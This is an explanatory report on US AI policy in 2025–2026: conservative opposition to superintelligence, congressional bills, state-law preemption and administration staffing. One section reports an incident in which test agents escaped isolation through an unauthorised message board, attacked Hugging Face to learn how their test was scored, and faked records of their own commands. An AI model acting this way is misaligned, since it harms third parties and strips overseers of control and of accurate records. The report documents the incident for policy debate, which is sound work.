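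By June 2025 Bannon was telling his listeners that AI would bring the most radical transformation in human history and that "the most irresponsible people" were building it, for money, power and eternal life. "It must be stopped," he said, in remarks that Salon quotes. His case relied on AI executives' forecasts, which he believed even though he distrusted their motives, so it would be weaker if those forecasts turned out to be sales talk.

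Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made the argument at the National Conservatism Conference that September, where Hawley also spoke. On a panel called "AI and the American Soul", he urged populists to wage a literal holy war on AI developers, whom he called "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He later confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, who had just compared technology founders with the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the industry sees humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. The phrase is best known from a 2014 post by Elon Musk, who hoped that people were not the bootloader but feared that they might be, whereas Miller presented the idea as the industry's own view. Even so,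 few people defended Sankar. Bannon, closing the conference, acknowledged that AI might have "tremendous upsides" but compared its dangers to a bottomless pit.

The first joint statement came in October 2025, when hundreds of public figures called for a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The conservative signers included Bannon, Beck and Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who had written to Trump that May, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The statement was easy to sign because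 it was so short. It didn't say who would enforce the ban or how inspectors would recognise superintelligence before it was built.

A conservative campaign called Humans First then made its case in its own letter. The broadest gathering was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned and a day after Trump called the danger a hoax. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people in a ballroom heard Sanders, followed directly by Bannon. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a pause. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers" but said he would not give the companies "carte blanche". The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

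### What conservatives add

Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies had too much power but disagreed about almost everything the government should do next. Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China. "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs," he said. Sanders wanted a treaty with China.

This concern with national sovereignty also offers a reply to Johnson and Trump, who say that an American slowdown would let China overtake the United States. If Washington could first cut China off from advanced chips and American research, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down. Cox seems to be thinking along these lines, since he wants Congress both to regulate frontier AI and to block sales of the necessary components to China. Expelling Chinese researchers is a much worse idea, even judged by its own aims, because it would slow American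 companies and give their Chinese rivals some of the best-trained people in the field. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had come from China.

Proof that a superintelligence would obey its owners would reassure most researchers who worry about loss of control, but not Bannon, because the owners are among the elites he distrusts. At the 2025 conference he said he didn't want Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, making decisions for Americans. He might worry more about a safe superintelligence controlled by three or four companies than about an unreliable one.

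The religious objection goes further, because it gives believers a reason to oppose superintelligence even if it were safe, well governed and generous. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that urges caution, told Woolf that evangelicals, who believe God made people in his image, conclude that "we are not to be superseded by anything else". He thinks "man's place in the cosmos" is the central question on the right. But lawmakers would struggle to use this belief to decide where to draw a line. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago and few churches objected, while a model that finds new drugs surpasses people at something more impressive. Believers would have to say which abilities, or combination of abilities, make a machine a rival to man.

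### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 of its agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* takes these figures from a review by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. No human directed the attack, and METR concluded that its main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the reviewers found that agents had successfully faked records of their own commands, though on a small scale. OpenAI didn't know about the attack for roughly a week, according to a House members'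 letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The incident closely fits the first three steps of the argument, since agents got round a barrier without human direction to do better at a task. It is not evidence of the fourth step, rapid self-improvement.

### Hawley's inquiry and his position

In the week that Coxon resigned, Hawley opened an inquiry through the Senate disaster management subcommittee, which he chairs. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he sent Sam Altman 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and asked for a wide range of internal documents. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from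 its own report and had not given the outside reviewers enough information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley's complaint about the reviewers is strong, because METR and Redwood could review only part of what happened. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, so any further demands will depend on them.

The letter cited the researchers who put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent. But at a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether they were right. MeriTalk reports that he wanted to stop "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us" and talk about who pays. He argued that an AI agent is a product, so a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if the agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

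Hawley's plan, which he had outlined in the Washington Post the day before, covers both makers and users. A company would be liable for recklessly designing an agent, and a user for recklessly deploying one. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards, or a user who knowingly let an agent commit a crime. Hawley says existing federal hacking laws should apply to AI companies. He said "no, no, no" to executives, whom he accused of wanting an exemption from antitrust law, permission to work together and a part in writing the rules.

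This position lets Hawley act without settling whether AI will kill anyone. It is a little like Sacks's, since both men rely on the courts, but Hawley would write the duty into federal law and back it with criminal penalties. The threat of prison, or even of a large judgment, might make executives more careful during training and testing, when most of the recent break-ins occurred. Like Sacks's approach, it does less about a disaster whose damages no company could pay. A company might also argue that it could not have foreseen what its agents did, though that defence has become harder to make since July.

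### What the other proposals would require

Hawley's second bill, with Richard Blumenthal, would act before anyone is hurt. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Under the text the senators introduced in September 2025, a company that did not take part could not release its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also give Congress options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalising it. Hawley told reporters the bill would put "a little more process" around testing that the administration already does informally. That undersells it, because a government agency that can keep a product off the market is close to the approval process that Sacks warns about, and a successor to Trump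 could use that power against companies he dislikes.

John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the commerce secretary could require developers to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean, and the bill's strength depends largely on that definition.

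Republicans tend to let the industry define how AI should be regulated. Thom Tillis, who rejected Trump's "hoax" claim, still wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves first, after which Congress could codify some of the results. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups, including the Institute for Family Studies, instead asked the government to set binding standards, require independent audits of the models, and leave states free to pass stricter laws.

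Moran wants the government to learn about incidents before deciding how to respond. Under his AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would decide which models are powerful enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days after discovery to report dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, signs that a model can speed up the development of stronger ones, and theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says that Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. The list follows the loss-of-control argument almost step by step. The bill's weakness is that the seven days begin only when the company notices an incident, and OpenAI took about a week to notice one in July.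 Moran's shutdown bill with Ted Lieu would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns.

In November Moran also became one of three chairs of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus will endorse and draft bills, and bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members after an incident, but it cannot compel companies to act, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members. Including the chairs, eight of the 29 are Republicans, three of them from Utah. Cox, Utah's governor, has asked Congress for similar measures, including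 mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations and protection for employees who raise concerns. Rascon reports in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* that Cox told CBS he did not want a moratorium.

Mike Rogers's call to slow down went further than any of these proposals, but he was a candidate, not a member of Congress, so no bill came with it. Somebody would also have to make the companies slow down together. Hawley has ruled out the antitrust exemption that might let them agree among themselves, and Johnson has ruled out a federal moratorium. The remaining option is for each company to slow down alone, which Sacks and Johnson recommend but Coxon thinks competition will prevent.

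| Proposal | When it would act | Status at last report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme | Before release | Introduced; no floor action by mid-September | Roll Call |
| Hawley's liability plan | After harm, or after a crime | Outlined 29 September; no bill the next day | MeriTalk |
| Thune–Klobuchar testing and reporting bill | Before release, perhaps with court orders | Under negotiation; no text by mid-September | Roll Call |
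| Moran's reporting bill | Within seven days of a discovery | Introduced | Gladewater Mirror |
| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill | During an emergency | Introduced; no floor action by mid-September | Roll Call |
| House caucus | Briefings after incidents | Launched 19 November | Rep. George Whitesides |
| Rogers's call to slow down | During development | Campaign statement, no bill | Mentioned above |

Most Republican senators still talk first about competition. At Hawley's hearing, Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged concerns about AI but said the country must not fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly made a similar point. Cruz, who will lose his committee chairmanship in January, has been more open to a deal. He said in November that he hoped both parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select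 committee on AI*.

### Who pays for the movement?

Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the Defense Department's graphic about effective altruism suggest that outside donors are funding the alarm about AI. This is hard to check because American charities must publish what they spend but can usually keep their donors' names private. The best evidence therefore comes from donors that disclose their own gifts.

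The Future of Life Institute organised both the October 2025 statement and the Pro-Human Assembly. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. Its largest gift was about $665 million in cryptocurrency, donated in 2021 by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Neither man is a typical liberal donor. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the institute, has long supported causes popular with effective altruists, and he led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. That link fits Sacks's suspicion, but the institute wants to prohibit what Coxon accuses Anthropic of racing to build.

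The charge is more accurate for some of the institute's allies. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm signed the September letter to the Senate, received about $5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the Democrats' largest donors in 2020. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman, and many of the letter's other signers, such as Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, are on the left. Open Philanthropy has also given to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Transformer, which published Woolf's account of how MAGA came to worry about AI safety, discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher. Miller has taught a university course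 on effective altruism.

The groups reply that they are bipartisan and that their opponents have far more money. Steinhauser is a Republican strategist who managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign. His colleague Peyton Hornberger called the $200 million that Meta, Andreessen's firm and others pledged to two super PACs in August 2025 "a staggering amount of money for this kind of issue". Encode AI, which also signed the letter, has faced nearly the opposite charge from Sacks's. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit from Musk, subpoenaed Encode for information about its backers, and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, denied that Musk had funded it.

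Donors have paid for some of the events at which conservatives warned about superintelligence, but Allen, Bannon and Hawley seem to hold their views for their own reasons. Allen published his book two years before the statement. Bannon wants to expel Chinese researchers, which no leading effective altruist proposes, and Hawley opposes the antitrust exemption that would make a coordinated slowdown easier. It is harder to judge whether the newer organisations that speak to Republicans about AI also hold their views independently, because the public knows much less about who funds them.

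## Should Washington be able to override state AI laws?

Republicans who agree on what AI companies should have to do often disagree about whether Washington or the states should enforce it, as the catastrophic-risk proposals of September 2026 showed. Conservatives have fought over this since May 2025. Supporters of a single national rule have had the president's backing for most of that time but have not yet passed a statute.

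### One Utah bill under six proposals

A federal statute can specify which state laws it preempts. If it doesn't, courts consider whether it is possible to obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs the federal one. Congress also decides how much states may still regulate. States may set a minimum wage above the federal one, for example, but the 1978 law that deregulated airlines bars them from regulating fares.

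Each federal proposal would have treated Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, differently. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Besides the safety plans and 15-day incident reports, it would have required a child-protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was foreseeably accessible to minors. The bill never became law, so the table describes a hypothetical in which Utah had passed it.

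| Proposal | Safety plans and incident reports | Child-protection plans |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Enforceable only if Utah gave up new broadband money | Exempt, unless they burdened AI too heavily |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | In force, but Utah could face a lawsuit and lose broadband money | The same |
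| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Barred for three years | Unclear, since the duty falls on the developer but concerns use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Barred, with no stated end date | In force |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | In force if stricter than the federal rules | In force |

The June 2026 draft depends on a distinction between building AI and using it, which can be hard to apply. Texas, for example, bans both building and deploying AI intended to encourage self-harm. Under the draft, the state could still have punished a company for deploying such a system, but perhaps not for building it, and the same company often does both.

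### The case for one national rule

Companies' first complaint is about contradictory duties. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example on a panel with Fiefia on 1 December 2026. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, Keith reports. Schruers also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance costs too much. The point about small businesses, like Vance's complaint about the GDPR, is a weak objection to a bill like Fiefia's, which was aimed at the largest developers.

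CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a poor measure of their cost, since a ban on fake campaign videos and a requirement to audit frontier models each count once. The group's economist has also estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends mostly on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

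Supporters of preemption can also appeal to self-government. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so if California regulates how developers train their models, Utah's residents live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. That gives Washington a much stronger claim to regulate how companies build models than how a Utah school or clinic uses them. Many Republicans already accept this reasoning about cars. In May 2025, the month the House passed the moratorium, Congress voted to cancel the federal waivers that let California set its own vehicle emissions rules.

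Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina cited competition with China in The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, saying that China is not regulating AI "on a province level". He was mostly right. Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted local AI regulations in 2022, chiefly to promote the industry, but the rules that bind Chinese chatbot companies come from the national government. Those rules are strict, so China's example is a better argument for a single set of national rules than for light regulation.

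### The conservative case for the states

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which can try different approaches and show Congress what works. Many conservatives also believe that people should be governed as close to home as possible. A Republican could hold both views and still let Washington set standards for training frontier models. Fiefia takes roughly this position, since he leaves the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

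Child-safety conservatives argue from their experience with social media. Section 230 bars state lawsuits that are inconsistent with it, so the states could do little while Congress failed to act. These conservatives expect the same to happen with AI if Washington removes state powers first and promises to legislate later. A time limit would not reassure them much. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on state taxes on internet access, renewed it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016. Fiefia worries instead that AI will change before the states get their powers back. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said.

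Conservatives also have reason to ask who will write the national standard. When the House passed the moratorium, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. After the midterm elections, Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. A standard that Democrats write could override the laws of Texas and Florida as easily as a Republican one could override California's.

These arguments are weaker when they defend every state law equally. A state that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human is regulating conversations with its own residents. But a believer in federalism could also object when a state decides how a company in another state may train its model, because that regulates people outside its borders.

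### The moratorium

The House put its ten-year moratorium into Trump's tax and spending bill, which it passed on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Under the clause, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" that regulated AI models or systems (Hung 2026). Hung points out that it would have blocked state laws whether or not they agreed with federal policy, and put no federal oversight in their place. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill but said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

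The Senate could pass the tax bill by a simple majority only if its provisions concerned taxes and spending. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would not have qualified, so Ted Cruz made it a condition of federal funding. His version offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, paid through the federal broadband programme, if they agreed not to enforce their AI laws. Opponents feared that the wording also put the programme's remaining funds of more than $40 billion at risk. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did the 17 Republican governors who signed Sarah Huckabee Sanders's letter, according to The Dispatch.

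On 29 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the proposed moratorium on state AI laws to five years. Their text also exempted laws on child safety and on the use of performers' names and voices, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have undone the exemption, because AI companies could argue in court that almost any child-safety law violated it. Child-safety groups and populists objected, and Blackburn withdrew the next day, saying that Congress had to pass protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act before stopping the states from acting.

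In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, and only Tillis voted to keep it. The count overstates the opposition, because once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to lose and its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them were enough to remove it if every Democrat agreed. Within weeks Cruz told reporters the moratorium would "absolutely" come back.

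The states' defenders won because the moratorium gave wavering Republicans nothing in exchange for the laws it would block. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the Republican chair of the Senate AI Caucus, still wanted a single national policy, but only if AI developers and patent and copyright owners agreed to it in advance. Some supporters of preemption also take AI's dangers seriously. Tillis, for example, later rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax.

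Cruz's next proposal, the SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, left state laws alone, although most of the AI companies' complaints by then were about laws in California, Colorado and New York. The bill would let an AI company ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that hindered it. The company would have to explain the risks and how it planned to reduce them. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed. If the agency responsible for a rule failed to answer in time, the office could treat that as consent. Cruz presented the bill as the first part of a larger framework that would deal with the states later.

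### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again that November to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump publicly called for one federal standard and suggested passing it in the defence bill. Ron DeSantis called the idea a subsidy to technology companies and warned that it would stop states from dealing with censorship, apps that prey on children, and data centres' demands for water and power. Hawley and Sanders opposed it too. A defence bill normally needs votes from both parties, and Democrats had no reason to help block state laws without getting something in return. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for the measure.

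Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a task force under the attorney general whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also threatened states' "non-deployment" broadband funding, the money left over after a state has paid to build its network. It called for a draft statute that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. That exemption applied only to the proposed statute, so the task force could still sue over child-safety laws.

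As DeSantis pointed out, the order cannot itself preempt state laws, so the task force needs an existing legal ground for challenging them. The order suggests arguing that some states are regulating commerce beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pork Californians eat. Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, wrote the opinion. States could also challenge the funding threat by arguing that Congress sets the conditions on federal money and said nothing about AI laws when it created the broadband fund in 2021.

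By the end of November 2026, no court had settled either question. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the order had singled out for criticism. Before any judge ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on notifying people. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. Polis, a Democrat, had publicly expressed misgivings when he signed the original act and had long wanted it changed.

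On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. If the commission adopts the statement, a company could cite it in court, but a judge would still decide what federal law requires.

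### Fiefia and the White House

The administration had its clearest success in Utah, where it needed no statute or court ruling. On 12 February 2026, after Fiefia's bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. It did not indicate that any amendment would change its position. Fiefia withdrew the bill and says he will bring it back in the coming session.

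He will do so as a senator. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent. Opposing the White House on AI did not end his career as a Utah Republican, but his win doesn't show that voters supported his AI bill, because candidates win primaries for many reasons.

On 20 March the White House released a legislative framework that instead asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state rules. Schruers welcomed it, but EPIC called it light on protection. The framework had no legal force, so its effect depended on whether anyone in Congress could write a bill based on it that Democrats would support. According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, administration officials' attitude to AI risks shifted markedly after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April. Until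 then, he writes, they had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws on it.

### One House bill under three names

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but left them free to regulate how the models are used. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. The federal duties would have expired along with the main limits on the states unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

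The duties in Obernolte's draft closely resemble those in Fiefia's state bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that developers would have had 15 days to report an incident, as in Fiefia's bill, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The draft also set its main threshold at the same $500 million in revenue. Four months earlier, the White House had called Fiefia's bill unfixable.

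Few conservatives who cared about state authority liked the draft. Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would use the freeze to get other state measures struck down in court. Bullock, who favours federal safety rules, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

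Obernolte and Trahan then broke up the package, which as one bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In July the Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package. The sponsors rewrote the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. In an account of the December panel, Keith calls it the Frontier AI Act and gives it the three-year limit that Fiefia criticised, but that limit comes from the June draft. Townhall was still using the older name in late November for the package that Obernolte still hoped to pass.

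The FRONTIER Act would override less state law than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their laws on privacy, consumer protection, minors and the use of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause, endorsed the new bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers obligations those states have already imposed, and a court might have to decide.

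In exchange, Washington would gain more power over the companies. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the developers' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. A Republican attorney general could therefore enforce the federal rules against an AI company even if a Democratic administration preferred not to, unless the federal government brought its own case.

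Two clauses outside the section on state laws also affect the states. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes licensed auditors immune from state lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, and leaves victims only a federal claim against them for wilful misconduct. The immunity does not cover developers, although Sacks accused the companies of seeking such protection. The act also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, those models could escape the federal duties, and a court that read "developers" broadly might still bar states from regulating them.

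### The governors, and a floor

On 22 November 2026, the National Governors Association published principles for regulating AI. Republican Mike Braun of Indiana and Democrat Wes Moore of Maryland lead its AI council, which also includes Spencer Cox and North Carolina's Josh Stein. In the principles, the governors ask Washington to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation, and warn that they will judge any preemption by the association's existing principles of federalism, according to Townhall (2026). According to a social media post reproduced by Townhall, the principles also call for independent audits of frontier models and for states to keep the power to protect workers, consumers and children when companies deploy AI.

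Braun and Cox would divide responsibility much as the June draft did, with Washington handling how companies build AI and the states handling how people use it. They do not argue that states should be free to pass any AI law. They differ from Obernolte mainly in wanting Congress to protect state laws explicitly and to consult governors before acting. DeSantis has been more suspicious of any federal involvement.

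The Democrats' victory has since shifted the House bill in the states' favour. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that protect people better than the bill does and override only weaker ones. She had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. On the day of the governors' announcement, Obernolte was still saying that Congress could pass a package before the end of the year. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will have to start again.

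A federal floor would protect Fiefia's bill if the bill were stricter than the federal law, but it would also protect California's stricter laws. A developer facing one strict state would probably follow that state's rules everywhere, so companies would get little of the uniformity they have lobbied for. Courts would also have to decide which law protects people better when one requires faster reports and the other requires more detailed ones. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to pass their own laws. That would satisfy few business Republicans, who want a single national rule because they expect it to be less strict.

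Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Republicans who want federal law to limit how strictly states can regulate AI can therefore still block a bill that sets minimum standards and lets states go further. But they cannot pass their own limit without Democratic votes, and if Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force, including the ones these Republicans most dislike.

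## Who has shaped AI policy inside the Trump administration?

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so federal policy since January 2025 has come mostly from Trump and his appointees. In the first year, the most influential appointees wanted few rules. During 2026, officials who deal with security and politics gained influence, and the administration began to test new models, restrict some and ask developers to accept audits. Trump kept insisting that AI would not cause a catastrophe.

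### The offices

| Office | Who has held it | Main part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI adviser | David Sacks, until March 2026 | Set the line against regulation |
| White House science office | Michael Kratsios | Drew up the AI Action Plan with Sacks |
| Commerce Department | Howard Lutnick | Licenses chip exports and tests new models |
| Defense Department | Pete Hegseth, with Emil Michael in charge of technology | Buys AI for the armed forces |
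| Chief of staff | Susie Wiles | Receives the Super Intelligence Force's reports, with Trump |
| Vice president | JD Vance | Speaks for the administration on AI and belongs to the Force |
| Director of national intelligence | Jay Clayton, since summer 2026 | Chairs the Force |

Sacks kept some of his technology investments while he worked on AI policy, under ethics waivers from the White House. His senior policy adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. Bannon told Mitchell in January 2026 that the White House technology staff were "basically captive" to what he calls the "Broligarchs". But Trump wanted AI built quickly and hired people who agreed. Krishnan's old job is evidence that he shared the firm's outlook, though not that the firm gave him orders.

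### What Trump repealed and what he kept

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the AI order that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The order had used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. The new administration did not impose similar requirements.

The administration did keep Biden's AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department team that tests AI models. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The team continued its testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it early access to their models under Biden, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI assess theirs before release, according to GigaLaw's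 *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

### After Sacks

Sacks announced in March 2026 that he was stepping away from his White House job, though he continued to co-chair the president's science and technology council. He had been a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days' work a year. People who spoke to The American Conservative thought his exit had left "something of a power vacuum", but none expected a radical change. The magazine judged that Trump's own views on AI were neither deeply rooted nor fixed, which gave both sides a reason to keep lobbying him.

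In May, the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) cited reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been pushing for guardrails. It suggested that an "AI safety movement within MAGA" might overtake the tech right in the White House. The institute favors that outcome, which is a reason to discount its forecast somewhat. But the administration's outlook had changed since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a critic of Anthropic, called the model's ability to find software flaws "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government.

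The first result was an order of 2 June that told officials to set up a voluntary framework under which the government and the companies would evaluate frontier models, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States much like shipping it abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June.

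Export controls were a poor tool for this, because a dangerous model does not become safe when only Americans can use it.

On 4 August officials met the large AI companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the results and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. Sacks had warned for a year that the biggest companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. Small developers cannot read the rules their larger rivals discussed with the White House, so they have more reason to worry about that influence than they had under most of the public bills he attacked.

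### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Over the same months, the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, was fighting Anthropic over who decides how the military uses AI. Anthropic was one of four companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person's approval. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons.

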